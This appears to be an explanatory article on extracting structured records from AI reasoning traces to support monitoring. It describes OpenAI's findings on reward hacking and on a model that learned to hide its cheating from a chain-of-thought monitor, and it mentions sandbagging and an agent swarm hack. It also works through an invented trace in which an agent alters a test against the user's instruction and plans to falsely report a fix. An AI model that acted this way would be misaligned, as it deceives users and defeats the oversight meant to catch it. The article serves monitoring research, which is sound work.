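# Structured extraction as a tool for monitoring AI reasoning at scale

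## Reasoning traces, monitors and information extraction

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its reasoning in ordinary text before it answers a question or takes an action. Researchers call this text, which can run to many pages, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. AI developers monitor these traces for signs that a model is cheating at its task, deceiving its users or following a plan that nobody approved. There are too many traces for people to read, so other language models read most of them and return a verdict on each. Information extraction, an older branch of language processing, turns free text into structured data about the things a text mentions, the links between them and the events they take part in. If overseers applied it to reasoning traces, they could query a database of what the traces contain instead of relying mostly on verdicts.

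### Why developers read traces

A model's final answer reveals little about how the model reached it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry association of AI developers, gives the usual argument for also reading the reasoning trace. Today's standard architectures cannot carry out a long sequence of reasoning without writing it down, so the trace often tracks the reasoning, though it isn't guaranteed to mirror the model's internal computation. This limit comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models. A Transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers for each new token (a word or a piece of one). The results of the last layers can return to the first only through the text the model writes, so a calculation too long for one pass has to leave its intermediate results in that text.

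*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading laboratories, argues that traces are worth monitoring because models need them as working memory on hard tasks and tend to think out loud even on easier ones. It also warns that developers could lose this opportunity, for instance by training traces to look good or by adopting architectures that reason without text.

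The faithfulness of a trace is the extent to which it reflects what drove the model's output. Monitorability is a separate, more practical notion, which the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines as the degree to which an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A trace can omit most of what shaped a piece of code and still be enough for a monitor that looks for cheating, if it plainly states that the model will skip the tests.

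### What a judge monitor does

A judge monitor is a language model that reads a reasoning trace, a record of actions, or both, and gives a verdict or a suspicion score. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) describes this arrangement as common. The developer's software prompts the judge with the trace and instructions about what to look for, and the judge returns a score, say from 0 to 100. If the score is above a threshold that the developer has chosen, the software blocks the action or sends the trace to a person for review. Otherwise the work continues, and usually nobody looks at the trace again.

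Four numbers describe how well a judge detects cheating. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 traces, 50 of which contain cheating. It flags 80 traces, and 40 of those are real cases.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 40 of 80, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of real cases that the judge finds: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 + 0.8), or about 0.62.
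- The false positive rate is the share of harmless traces that the judge flags: 40 of 950, or about 4%.

Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. The rarer the misbehaviour, the larger the share of flags that are wrong at a given false positive rate. If the same judge read a million traces containing 50 cases of misbehaviour, it would find about 40 of them but also flag about 42,000 harmless traces, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

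### OpenAI's study of 2025

The best-known early test of such a judge appeared in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a March 2025 OpenAI paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They monitored a reasoning model, the company's most advanced at the time, during its training. The model worked as an agent, able to open and edit files as well as write text. Each task gave it a code repository and a reward if all the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) passed. This kind of reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task to collect the reward without doing the work. In one trace, the model wrote that the tests checked only a certain function, that a genuine solution would be hard, and that it could "fudge" by making a verification function always return true.

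The judge was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it monitored, with a simple prompt to look for hacks of this kind. The researchers ran it as an action monitor, which was given only the agent's tool calls and final outputs, and as a trace monitor, which was also given the reasoning. To score the monitors, the researchers had to know which runs contained a hack, and that information isn't available for most kinds of cheating. They therefore used two hacks that had spread through nearly all the training tasks. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised an exception that made the testing software skip them. Both left a recognizable string in the code, so the researchers could find them afterward with a simple text pattern.

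Measured against that pattern, the action monitor had a recall of 60% and the trace monitor 95%. The gap was widest for the early exit, at 40% against 93%. The trace monitor's precision was slightly lower, at 77% against 81%, but this difference is hard to interpret because the judge was looking for any misbehaviour, and a correct flag on some other hack counted as an error. The trace monitor also found rarer hacks, such as decompiling leftover files to recover the reference solution, but it is unknown how many of these it missed. The measured results therefore cover only two crude and very frequent hacks, and for the rest Baker and colleagues had only the impression that the monitor missed little. A later conference paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (2026), used a much broader set of evaluations and also found that trace monitoring outperforms action-only monitoring, and that longer traces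 are typically easier to monitor.

Baker and colleagues then tried using the judge in training. They gave a less advanced model similar coding tasks and told it not to edit the tests, but left it able to. A run counted as cheating if the code passed with the model's changes to the tests and failed without them. Under the ordinary reward, the model cheated more as training went on and did so openly in its trace. By halfway through, a judge that read only the trace caught almost every case.

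In another training run, the model earned its reward only if the tests passed and the judge raised no flag. This model cheated less and produced more honest solutions than the one from ordinary training. It still cheated at a significant rate, but the judge's recall fell to nearly zero because the model had learned to keep its intention out of the trace. OpenAI's account for general readers, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), compares traces from the two models. The trace from ordinary training contains an explicit plan to skip every test. The other trace covers possible causes of a bug and only briefly mentions adapting the test, after which the model deletes the test's only check. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on traces.

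The judge in that experiment could not see the model's actions, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such simple cheating would not have worked if it could. A gutted test is easy to spot in the code. But the experiment is still relevant to any method that uses only the trace, such as information extraction.

Their paper also gives faithfulness a usable definition. Let *z* be the trace and *v* some property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it tampered with a test. The trace is faithful with respect to *v* if it contains all the information relevant to predicting *v* (that is, if *z* is a sufficient statistic for *v*). It is legible to a particular monitor if that monitor can use the information. If a monitor fails and a better one succeeds on the same traces, the traces contained the information but the first monitor couldn't use it. When every monitor fails, we can't be certain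 whether the traces lacked the information or the monitors were unable to use it.

Monitoring with language models has since become routine. Baker and colleagues already described reading deployed models' traces as standard practice at AI laboratories, and *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that companies, third-party organisations and governments use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call these monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its model-based reviewer as now one of several layers, between probes of the model's internal activations and agents that investigate. Reliance on monitors has grown even as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026)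 and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) warn that the evidence monitors depend on is weakening.

### Information extraction

The text pattern that Baker and colleagues used as their yardstick was a very simple extractor. An extractor is any program or model that turns text into structured data. Theirs could recognise two things, but only because people had already discovered the hacks and knew what string to look for. General-purpose extraction has wider aims, but it also depends on someone deciding beforehand what is worth finding.

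Information extraction developed through public contests. From 1987 to the late 1990s, the US government sponsored the Message Understanding Conferences, where research teams competed to fill in fixed templates with details from naval messages and, later, news reports. In the 2000s, the Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) programme then set standard categories of entity, relation and event, and researchers still test extractors on its annotated texts.

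The survey *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the three classic tasks with one sentence: "In 1997, Steve Jobs returned as CEO of Apple."

- Entity recognition finds the things that the text refers to and assigns each a type. Here the entities are Steve Jobs, a person, and Apple, an organisation.
- Relation extraction finds labelled links between items. The output is a triple: Steve Jobs, works for, Apple.
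- Event extraction finds something that happens, along with its participants, which the field calls arguments. The word "returned" signals an event of the type "start position", with Jobs as the employee and Apple as the employer.

The year is missing from all three outputs, and so is the fact that Jobs had worked at Apple before. The list of entity, relation and event types that an extractor may output is its schema, and whatever the schema has no place for drops out. (Some extractors work with an open set of categories and make up labels as they go, which avoids this loss but makes the results harder to compare.)

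Reasoning traces need one addition to this scheme. A news report mostly describes things that happened, whereas a trace is full of things that the model thought about and never did. "We could skip the tests, but that would be cheating" involves the same participants and the same event as a real plan to skip them. An extractor for traces therefore has to capture the event's status, meaning whether the text presents it as considered, planned, rejected, done or denied. It should also keep the source span, the exact stretch of text that the item came from. An extracted item stored with its type, arguments, status and source span is a record. From the trace that OpenAI published of a model about to skip every test, an extractor might produce this one:

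| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Event: disable tests |
| Arguments | Who: the model; what: all tests; where: the file conftest.py |
| Status | Planned |
| Source span | "This should skip all tests. Let's proceed to add this to conftest.py" |

Precision, recall and F1 can be computed for extraction by counting records instead of flags, but the false positive rate cannot, because there is no way to count the records an extractor correctly left out. An extractor's scores are therefore hard to compare with a judge's until the records are converted into a decision about the whole trace.

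### The case for records

A 2026 investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows how much material there can be to read. METR was looking into the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the swarm left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and some 1.2 million file fragments from an unauthorised message board. METR gave much of the reading to other AI agents, on which it spent roughly $400,000. Its investigators warned that these agents were often unreliable, and that one of the models often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing.

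Judges can still be accurate. Hall and Thompson tested several recent models as judges on transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled. At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding ability). Hall and Thompson consider such judges extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but inadequate when an overseer has to catch nearly every case.

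The argument for storing records is that they can be searched later for behavior that nobody was looking for when the traces were first read. Suppose a laboratory has stored only verdicts on several million traces and then learns of a trick that its judge's prompt never mentioned, such as copying a password out of a particular configuration file. A suspicion score of 35 doesn't show which files or passwords were involved, so the laboratory has to pay for a judge to read every trace again. If it had stored records, and if the schema covered files and credentials, it could search for the file by name.

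The number of flagged traces also depends on the judge, the prompt and the threshold, so changing any of them can shift the total even if the monitored models behave exactly as before. A count of events with the type "disable tests" and the status "done" similarly depends on the extractor, but an outsider with access to the stored records can repeat the count and open the source spans to see which entries are wrong. An engineer who thinks a record misreads the trace can point to the relevant sentence, which is harder to do with a bare score. Extraction loses part of this advantage if developers require the judge to quote the passage that raised its score.

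So far this argument rests mostly on how the two methods work, because researchers have done little to test extraction as a tool for oversight. Records could be easier to search, recount and contest than verdicts and still be too inaccurate to rely on. They could also be accurate records of traces that leave out information an overseer needs. It is still unclear whether information extraction can turn the reasoning text of AI models into records that overseers can search, count and check, and how useful those records are when the text omits or disguises what matters.

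## How a reasoning trace is turned into records

A trace in which a model refuses to cheat can contain nearly the same words as a trace in which it cheats, so an extractor has to do more than find suspicious phrases. The invented trace below contains both a refusal and a deed. A coding agent is repairing a billing program and writes this text between its actions:

> The test test_refund in tests/test_billing.py still fails. It expects 19.99 but refund() returns 20.00. I could just change the expected value to 20.00, but the user said not to touch the tests, so I'll look at the rounding in billing.py instead. I switched it to Decimal and ran the suite again, but the test still fails. Three other functions depend on this rounding, so fixing it properly would take a while. Maybe the test is just wrong. The grader probably only runs the suite anyway. I went back to the earlier idea and updated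 that file so it expects 20.00. All 42 tests pass now. I'll tell the user the rounding bug is fixed.

(Decimal is a Python number type that avoids certain rounding errors.) The agent considers changing the test, drops the idea because the user has forbidden it, then changes the test anyway once the proper fix looks slow. It also plans to tell the user, falsely, that the bug is fixed. A human reader sees all this in a few seconds, but an extractor has to identify it in stages, and a mistake at any stage can leave the tampering out of the records or make an agent that did nothing wrong appear to have tampered.

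### Choosing what to record

Before extraction can begin, someone has to write a schema. A closed schema has a fixed list of event types, so it misses events that nobody foresaw. With an open schema, the extractor may record the same kind of act under several names, such as "edit expected value", "adjust assertion" and "fix test". Li, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Event Extraction in Large Language Model*, that closed schemas also make extractors easier to train, while open ones require models that can handle event types they have not seen before.

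A sensible compromise for oversight is a closed list with an "other" type. People periodically read the records filed under "other" and use them to define new types. *OwlSight* (2026) describes a trained monitor for reasoning traces that takes a similar approach. Its developers specified some of the things to watch for in advance and drew others from unlabelled traces.

The best-known closed schemas come from news, and they fit traces badly. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Events* (2005) lists eight groups of events: life, movement, transactions, business, conflict, contact, personnel and justice. None covers editing a file. The list of types is easy to replace, but some of the annotation rules also cause trouble. Annotators may take an event's arguments only from the sentence that mentions the event. This works for "The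 explosion killed 7 and injured 20", but it leaves "Done." with no arguments. Only entities can be arguments, so one event can't be part of another. The agent's last sentence is a planned statement about a supposed repair, and under this rule a record of the statement would omit what the agent intends to say.

These types illustrate where a schema for oversight might start. Nobody has tested whether they are the right ones.

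| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Instruction understood | What the model takes its task to be |
| Restriction noticed | A rule or limit that the model mentions |
| Alteration of a check | A change to a test, grader, monitor or log |
| Belief about being tested | A guess about who checks the work and how, or whether the situation is real |
| Claim about work done | What the model tells others about its results, or means to tell them |

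The third type has a neutral name because developers often change tests for good reasons. An extractor that had to separate "cheating" from "maintenance" would be doing a judge monitor's job with less context. If the extractor records only that a check was altered, an overseer can later search for alterations in traces that also contain a restriction on touching the tests. The type covers both planned and completed alterations because the status field already separates them. If "plan to alter a check" were a separate type, a plan that the model rejected would not fit any type.

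Researchers have built schemas for reasoning before, though for a different purpose. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sort the steps of a trace into seventeen categories, including hypothesis generation, branch changing, counterfactual thinking and self-monitoring. The categories describe a step's role in the reasoning rather than its subject, so an idea for tampering with a test and an idea for solving an integral could get the same label. Still, the list shows how much of a trace consists of material that news reports rarely contain.

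Chen and colleagues applied it to 277,534 steps, mostly from mathematics, and a language model did most of the labelling. The model's agreement with human experts, corrected for chance, was 0.81 over all steps but 0.59 when every category counted equally, because it did worse on rare categories. That is a bad sign for oversight, because the events that matter most there are probably rare too.

### Splitting the trace and finding what it refers to

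The extractor's input is the raw trace, and the first stage usually cuts it into steps. *TRACES* (2026) notes that researchers don't agree on what a step is. Most of them cut at every blank line. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested this method on 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces. Three language models voted on whether the reasoning moved on to something new at each point. It did at about 30% of the blank lines, and at only 1% to 2.5% of comparison points inside a step. This suggests that steps made this way seldom mix topics, but most of the cuts fall in the middle of a topic. *StepWiser* (2025) points out that a cut in a mathematical trace can separate an explanation from its equation.

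The first paragraph of the billing trace has the opposite problem, since it contains an idea, a rejection and a new plan. Splitting it at every sentence would separate the three, but the piece containing "so that's out" wouldn't mention what is out. In Chen and colleagues' data, 82.2% of paragraphs fitted exactly one category.

Another method cuts the trace at words that signal a turn in the reasoning. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used a pattern search to find markers such as "Therefore" and "However", then merged any fragment shorter than 100 characters with its neighbour. For one model's answers to graduate-level science questions, the resulting cuts agreed 91.5% with those made by GPT-5 Mini. The billing trace has hardly any such markers. The words that signal its turns are "No",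 "Hmm" and "Going back", so a word list made for science answers would probably need rewriting for coding agents.

A language model can also split the trace into pieces. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) warns that the model's cuts change from one run to the next and that it may alter the text as it copies. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) guards against alterations by requiring that the pieces, joined in order, reproduce the original character for character. Ordinary software can check this by comparing the joined pieces with the original.

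The second stage extracts a list of entities from the steps. In the billing trace, these include the agent, the user, the grader, two files, a test and a function. File and function names have recognizable forms, so a simple pattern finds most of them. It is harder to work out which entity a word like "it" refers to, a task called coreference resolution. The first "it" in the trace refers to the test, and the second, in "Switched it to Decimal", refers to the rounding.

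The most important reference to resolve is "that file". The agent last named billing.py, so an extractor that picks the nearest candidate will conclude that the agent updated billing.py, an ordinary repair. Only the words "the earlier idea" indicate that the agent meant tests/test_billing.py. The illustrative schema has no type for ordinary repairs, so this one wrong link would leave the tampering out of the records.

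Traces also leave out subjects, as in "Switched it to Decimal" and "Ran the suite again". Many languages routinely drop subjects, and an annual contest in coreference resolution scores systems on recovering them. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026) reports that the best systems reach an F1 of 90 or more for unstated subjects in Spanish and Polish, but it gives no such scores for English. For a single agent's trace, an extractor can usually assume that the missing subject is the agent. This assumption fails when several agents write to the same log, or when the agent copies notes from someone else's bug report.

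The third stage links the items with relations. Some relations are simple facts about the setting, such as "test_refund is in tests/test_billing.py". Others connect steps, such as "the user's instruction is the reason for the rejection". Banfi and colleagues have a small language model assign every pair of steps a link type (inference, background knowledge, observation, reflection on the reasoning, repetition, or none). This takes a lot of compute for long traces, since 200 steps make 19,900 pairs.

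It also works best where the text marks the connection. The word "so" links the rejection to the user's instruction, but nothing in the text links the agent's change of mind to the remark that a proper fix "would take a while". A reader infers that this is the motive, but an extractor has to either leave it out or record something the text doesn't state.

### From events to records

Event extraction starts from a trigger, the word that most clearly expresses the event, and collects the arguments around it. In "I could just change the expected value to 20.00", the trigger is "change" and the arguments are the agent, the old value and the new one. The extractor then has to map different wordings to the same event type. "Change the expected value" and "update that file so it expects 20.00" share only a form of "expect", but both describe altering a check. To interpret a word like "Done", the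 extractor needs the sentence before it.

With the illustrative schema, a careful extractor would turn the billing trace into seven records:

| No. | Type | Arguments | Status | Source span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alteration of a check | Who: the agent; what: expected value in test_refund; where: tests/test_billing.py | Considered | "I could just change the expected value to 20.00" |
| 2 | Restriction noticed | From: the user; covers: the tests | Done | "the user said not to touch the tests" |
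| 3 | Alteration of a check | As in record 1 | Rejected | "so that's out" |
| 4 | Belief about being tested | Who checks: the grader; how: runs the test suite only | Considered | "The grader probably only runs the suite anyway" |
| 5 | Alteration of a check | As in record 1 | Planned | "update that file so it expects 20.00" |
| 6 | Alteration of a check | As in record 1 | Done | "Done" |
| 7 | Claim about work done | To: the user; content: the rounding bug is fixed | Planned | "I'll tell the user the rounding bug is fixed" |

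The statuses suit actions better than beliefs, so record 4 uses "considered" as an imperfect stand-in for "probably". "Done" in record 6 means that the text presents the edit as done. The log of the agent's actions would show whether it changed the file.

Records 1, 3, 5 and 6 all concern the same edit, but merging them would lose the most useful information in the table for oversight, which is that the agent knew of the restriction, obeyed it and then broke it. Banfi and colleagues merge repeated steps, which suits their study of argument structure. The pipeline of Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), which turns traces about logic puzzles into linked claims, removes exact duplicates but keeps repeated events separate. The billing records could follow the same rule, with a "same act" relation linking the four.

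Suppose the extractor ignored status. The table would then show four alterations of a check where there was one. A worse case is a second agent that writes the same first paragraph, repairs the rounding honestly and stops. The extractor would still produce this record for it:

| Type | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Alteration of a check | Who: the agent; what: expected value in test_refund; where: tests/test_billing.py |

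This record is identical to the record of the real edit. An overseer who counted such records would count refusals to cheat as cheating, and models that openly discuss their restrictions before obeying them would look worst.

### Event status, negation and factuality

Linguists have studied this problem as event factuality, which is whether a text presents an event as a fact, a possibility or something that did not happen. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) set out a scheme for news that others still use. The annotator first removes negation and words like "could" from the description of the event, so the agent's idea becomes "The agent changes the expected value". The annotator then records whether the text presents this neutral event as happening or not happening, and whether it presents that as certain, probable or possible.

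Each answer describes the position of a particular source, such as the agent or a document it cites. If an agent writes "The README says the old tests are obsolete", the claim that the tests are obsolete is certain according to the README but undecided for the agent. An extractor that dropped the source would record the README's claim as the agent's own belief.

The neutral event corresponds to a record's type and arguments, and what the annotator strips away becomes the status. But FactBank's annotators judge each sentence on its own, so they would mark the agent's first idea as possible even though the agent rejects it in the next sentence. A scale of certainty also doesn't measure intention. An agent that mentions an option in passing and one that has decided on it are both describing something that hasn't happened yet.

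The ACE guidelines are cruder on this point. They label each event as either asserted by the author as real or "other", and "He thought about paying up", "He was ordered to return to Moscow" and "He said he would leave town" all count as "other". Separate fields for tense and negation capture some of the differences between these events, but they don't distinguish an order from a promise, and an overseer would want to know whether an action was ordered or promised.

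An extractor trained on ordinary prose also learns to assume that a mentioned event nearly always took place, which is often false in a reasoning trace. *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) labelled the factuality of 112,276 events, and 105,209 of them (94%) were plain facts, meaning events that the text says happened. The best trained model in its tests had an F1 of 96% on plain facts, 60% on events that the text says did not happen, and 47% on possible events. GPT-4 did not do better overall. Current models are much stronger, but an extractor trained on such data would still learn the same assumption.

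In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) gave language models the full FactBank task of finding events, finding sources and assigning a status for each source. The best F1 was 66% with a single prompt, and 72% when a small trained program found the events first. For sources other than the author, F1 never rose above 25%. The most common error was choosing the wrong source, often the author instead of the person quoted. Models also assigned wrong statuses, for example by treating the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple" as real or probable. An extractor that made this mistake on a trace would report that the model made an edit it had only considered.

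Hospitals have the most practical experience with status, because software that reads "no sign of pneumonia" must not record that the patient has pneumonia. A standard set of clinical labels marks a condition as present, absent, possible, hypothetical, conditional or belonging to someone else. *Beyond Negation Detection* (2025) reports near-perfect results on most of these labels, but somewhat weaker results on "possible" and "hypothetical".

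*ClinicalBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a classifier based on trigger phrases. Its F1 for negation was 97%, but only half of its "possible" labels were correct, in a test with just 15 such cases. A search system that used the classifier's labels still did 16 points better on questions where status mattered, even though only about 16% of the recorded facts had a status other than "present".

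An extractor can therefore catch an explicit "no" fairly easily, but "maybe" is harder. The billing agent's rejection is easy to catch because the agent writes "so that's out". Many ideas in real traces probably get no such verdict, because the model mentions an option and moves on. An extractor should leave these as "considered", since the text gives no ground for "rejected". None of these studies used reasoning traces, so they don't show how often an extractor would get the status of a model's plans right.

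### How language models produce records

Before language models, most extractors were trained taggers. Xu and colleagues explain in their survey that a tagger marks each word in a sentence as the beginning, inside or end of an item, as an item by itself, or as outside any item. It can only mark words that are in the text, so its source spans are always exact. But it needs annotated examples of every type, so adding a type requires more annotation and training.

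A general language model writes the records as new text, with the schema in its prompt. Adding a type can be as simple as adding a paragraph to the prompt, which suits oversight because the need for a type often becomes clear only after an incident. The definition of the third illustrative type might read: "Any change to a test, expected value, grader, monitor or log, whether the model makes it or only mentions it. Record each mention separately. Do not judge whether the change was allowed." The prompt would also explain each status and include a few near misses, such as an agent that reads a test without changing it. The drawback of this flexibility is that the model can write something that isn't in the trace.

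The records also have to be readable by a database. Developers usually ask for JSON, a standard text format for structured data, and many enforce it with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates weighted by probability. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how a tool called Outlines turns a JSON schema into a state machine that tracks the position in the record and blocks every token that would break the format there.

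Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out what this does to the model's answers. Let *P*(*Y*) be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the answer *Y*, and let *Z*ₜ be the total probability, at step *t*, of the tokens that the format allows. Blocking the others and rescaling divides the probability of each allowed token by *Z*ₜ. If *Y* obeys the format, its new probability is

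*P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₜ),

with one factor for each token up to the last. No factor is larger than 1, so the probability of a correct answer can only rise or stay the same. The proof requires that the format allows the correct answer, and this condition is easy to violate in extraction. If the status field accepts only "planned" and "done", the model can't write "rejected", and the constraint forces it to file the agent's refusal as one or the other. A status field therefore needs every value that might be true, as well as "unclear".

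Studies disagree about how constrained decoding affects accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that it did no harm when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. They attribute most of the losses in earlier studies to changes in the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that enforcing the format by itself lowered one model's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points and another's by 25.3. Scoring may explain part of the gap, because Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, which favours enforcement. Anyone building an extractor would have to compare constrained and unconstrained decoding on their own model.

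Two precautions are easy to take: letting the model reason freely before it puts its findings into the format, and keeping the records flat, as in the table above. *ExtractBench* (2026) found that the structured-output services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each supported only part of the JSON schema standard, and that accuracy could fall on large or deeply nested schemas even when the output was valid.

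Output that follows the schema can still be wrong, as *Inference for Reasoning Models* points out. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models. Nearly all the output followed the schema, but the best model got only 83% of the values right on short texts and 24% on meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict, since a correct item in the wrong place in a list counted as an error. But the transcripts are the texts in the study most like a reasoning trace, because they are long, informal and full of half-finished thoughts.

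Many developers therefore add a second pass that looks for unsupported records. Berdoz and colleagues do this on real traces. Their pipeline splits a trace into sentences and runs two extractors over it. One starts from fixed patterns and uses a language model to fill the gaps, and the other uses a language model alone. Every claim keeps a reference to its source sentences. A language model then checks the combined claims against their surrounding text, in batches of 200, and discards those that the text doesn't support. The pipeline gives each remaining claim an identifier and a place in the order of the trace, and labels the tentative ones.

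This is easier for logic puzzles than it would be for the billing agent, because the types of claim follow from each puzzle's rules and software can check most claims against the puzzle itself. Even so, when the researchers inspected 200 of the inferences that the pipeline had drawn between claims, they found 75.5% fully correct, counting an inference as a failure if it lacked even one premise.

For the billing trace, the second pass would have two parts. The first is a text search that checks whether the source span occurs word for word in the trace. This takes very little compute and catches invented quotations. It would not catch an error in record 1 if its status were given as "done", because the agent did write "I could just change the expected value to 20.00". The second part is for a person or a model to read the span and decide whether it supports the status. Evidence from ordinary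 text suggests that this is harder. In *MAVEN-FACT*, GPT-4 had an F1 of 42.5% on the status of events that weren't plain facts, but only 19.5% when it also had to identify the words that showed the status.

A second pass can also only remove records. If the first pass takes "that file" to mean billing.py and omits the edit, the second pass has no record of the edit to check. The first pass should therefore record anything that might qualify. Software can then store each remaining record with its position in the trace and the versions of the schema and extractor that produced it. This lets a later reader tell whether a record is missing because the agent never mentioned an edit or because the schema had no type for it yet.

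## Existing systems that parse reasoning into graphs

Researchers have built several systems that turn each reasoning trace into a graph, where the nodes are pieces of reasoning and the edges are links between them. Most of these researchers wanted to learn what distinguishes good reasoning from bad, or to pick the best of several answers, rather than to catch a model that cheats. Their results are still useful for oversight because they come from real reasoning traces rather than news reports or hospital notes.

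### From trees to graphs

Two systems from 2025, LCoT2Tree and ReJump, turn a trace into a tree of paragraphs. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model's first attempt at a solution forms a chain, and a new branch starts wherever the model checks its work or goes back to try something else. LCoT2Tree has four kinds of link and ReJump has three, but neither sorts paragraphs into types. These trees work well for tasks where a model tries one combination after another, such as making 24 from four given numbers.

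A tree cannot show a step that draws on two earlier branches, because each paragraph has only one parent. The billing agent's decision to alter the test, for example, draws on both the earlier idea of changing the expected value and the guess that the grader only runs the test suite. A single paragraph can also contain several steps. The billing agent proposes a change, rejects it and chooses another plan in one sentence.

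Most newer systems use a directed acyclic graph instead. A node can have any number of incoming links, and every link runs from an earlier step to a later one, so there are no loops. This matches how a model writes, since each step can depend only on text that already exists.

### ReasoningFlow's steps and links

ReasoningFlow, the system that Lee and colleagues built, has the most detailed labels. A node is usually a sentence, but the system splits a sentence whose clauses do different jobs, such as one that gives a value for *x* and then announces a check. Text from outside the trace, such as the user's task or the output of a tool, has the label "context". Every other node gets one of eight types:

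| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Planning | What the model will do next |
| Fact | Knowledge that comes neither from the task nor from earlier steps |
| Reasoning | A conclusion or calculation based on earlier steps |
| Restatement | A repetition of the task or of an earlier step |
| Assumption | A premise that the model marks as possibly false |
| Example | A concrete case of a general idea |
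| Reflection | A judgement or feeling about earlier steps |
| Conclusion | An intermediate or final answer to the question |

The links have fourteen labels in four groups. The first group shows where a step comes from and includes "infer", which connects a premise to a result, and "execute", which connects a plan to the step that carries it out. Links in the second group lead to plans and include "proceed", "verify" and "backtrack". The third group records the model's attitude to an earlier step as positive, negative or uncertain. The last group, "support" and "attack", connects statements that agree or conflict. If the model writes "This seems wrong", the link is negative, but if it replaces the wrong value with another, the link is an attack.

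Lee and colleagues designed these labels for mathematics, science and debate. Applied to the billing trace, they would probably give something like this:

| Piece of the trace | Node type | Incoming links |
|---|---|---|
| "I could just change the expected value to 20.00" | Planning | Proceed, from the failing test |
| "but the user said not to touch the tests" | Restatement | Restate, from the user's instruction |
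| "so I'll look at the rounding in billing.py instead" | Planning | Backtrack, from the first plan; proceed, from the restated instruction |
| "I went back to the earlier idea and updated that file" | Unclear | Execute, from the first plan |

The last piece has no obvious type because none of the eight is meant for an action the model has carried out. The links are more useful, since they show an agent that dropped a plan because of an instruction and later carried it out anyway, which is the pattern an overseer would want to find. But like Chen and colleagues' categories, the labels don't show what a step is about, so an overseer would also need the event types and arguments of ordinary extraction.

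### How reliable the labels are

Four members of Lee's team annotated 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all, from a model's answers to questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two people labelled each trace independently. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.885 for node types and 0.919 for links. These figures are high, but one of the researchers had already divided the traces into nodes, so they don't measure disagreement about where a step begins or ends. The annotators' team had also designed the scheme, and outsiders with only the written guidelines might agree less.

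The automatic version works in three stages.

1. Simple rules divide the trace into paragraphs, and a language model cuts these into nodes. If the pieces don't match the original text exactly, software finds the closest alignment.
2. A language model assigns a type to every node in one pass. It picks out the conclusions in a separate pass, because it sometimes left them out when it had to label everything together.
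3. For each node, a language model lists the smallest set of earlier nodes that the node depends on and labels each link. The prompt offers only the labels that the node's type allows.

Lee and colleagues used this procedure on 1,260 traces with about 247,700 steps. The traces came from five models, two of which were not reasoning models, and covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating topics.

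The researchers compared the procedure's output with the 31 hand-annotated traces. The best F1 scores were 0.865 for node types and 0.646 for links. Both scores are for models that were given the human segmentation, so they don't reflect any segmentation errors. When a model segmented the traces itself, most disagreements came from either the model or the human splitting a sentence that the other had left whole. The researchers judged from examples that this changed the graphs little.

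Errors in node type cause some of the link errors. For instance, if the model labels a reflection as reasoning, the prompt for the next stage no longer includes a "negative" link as an option. The scheme itself seems to be less of a problem, because two people's agreement on links was 0.919, while the best model's agreement with people was only 0.677 on the same scale. A weaker model, with an F1 of 0.583, labeled the links in 289 of the 1,260 traces because requests to the stronger model kept failing.

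In a second check, one person went through the automatic annotations of 30 traces, correcting labels and adding or removing links. The automatic annotations scored much higher this time, with an F1 of 0.909 for node types and 0.869 for links when measured against the corrected versions.

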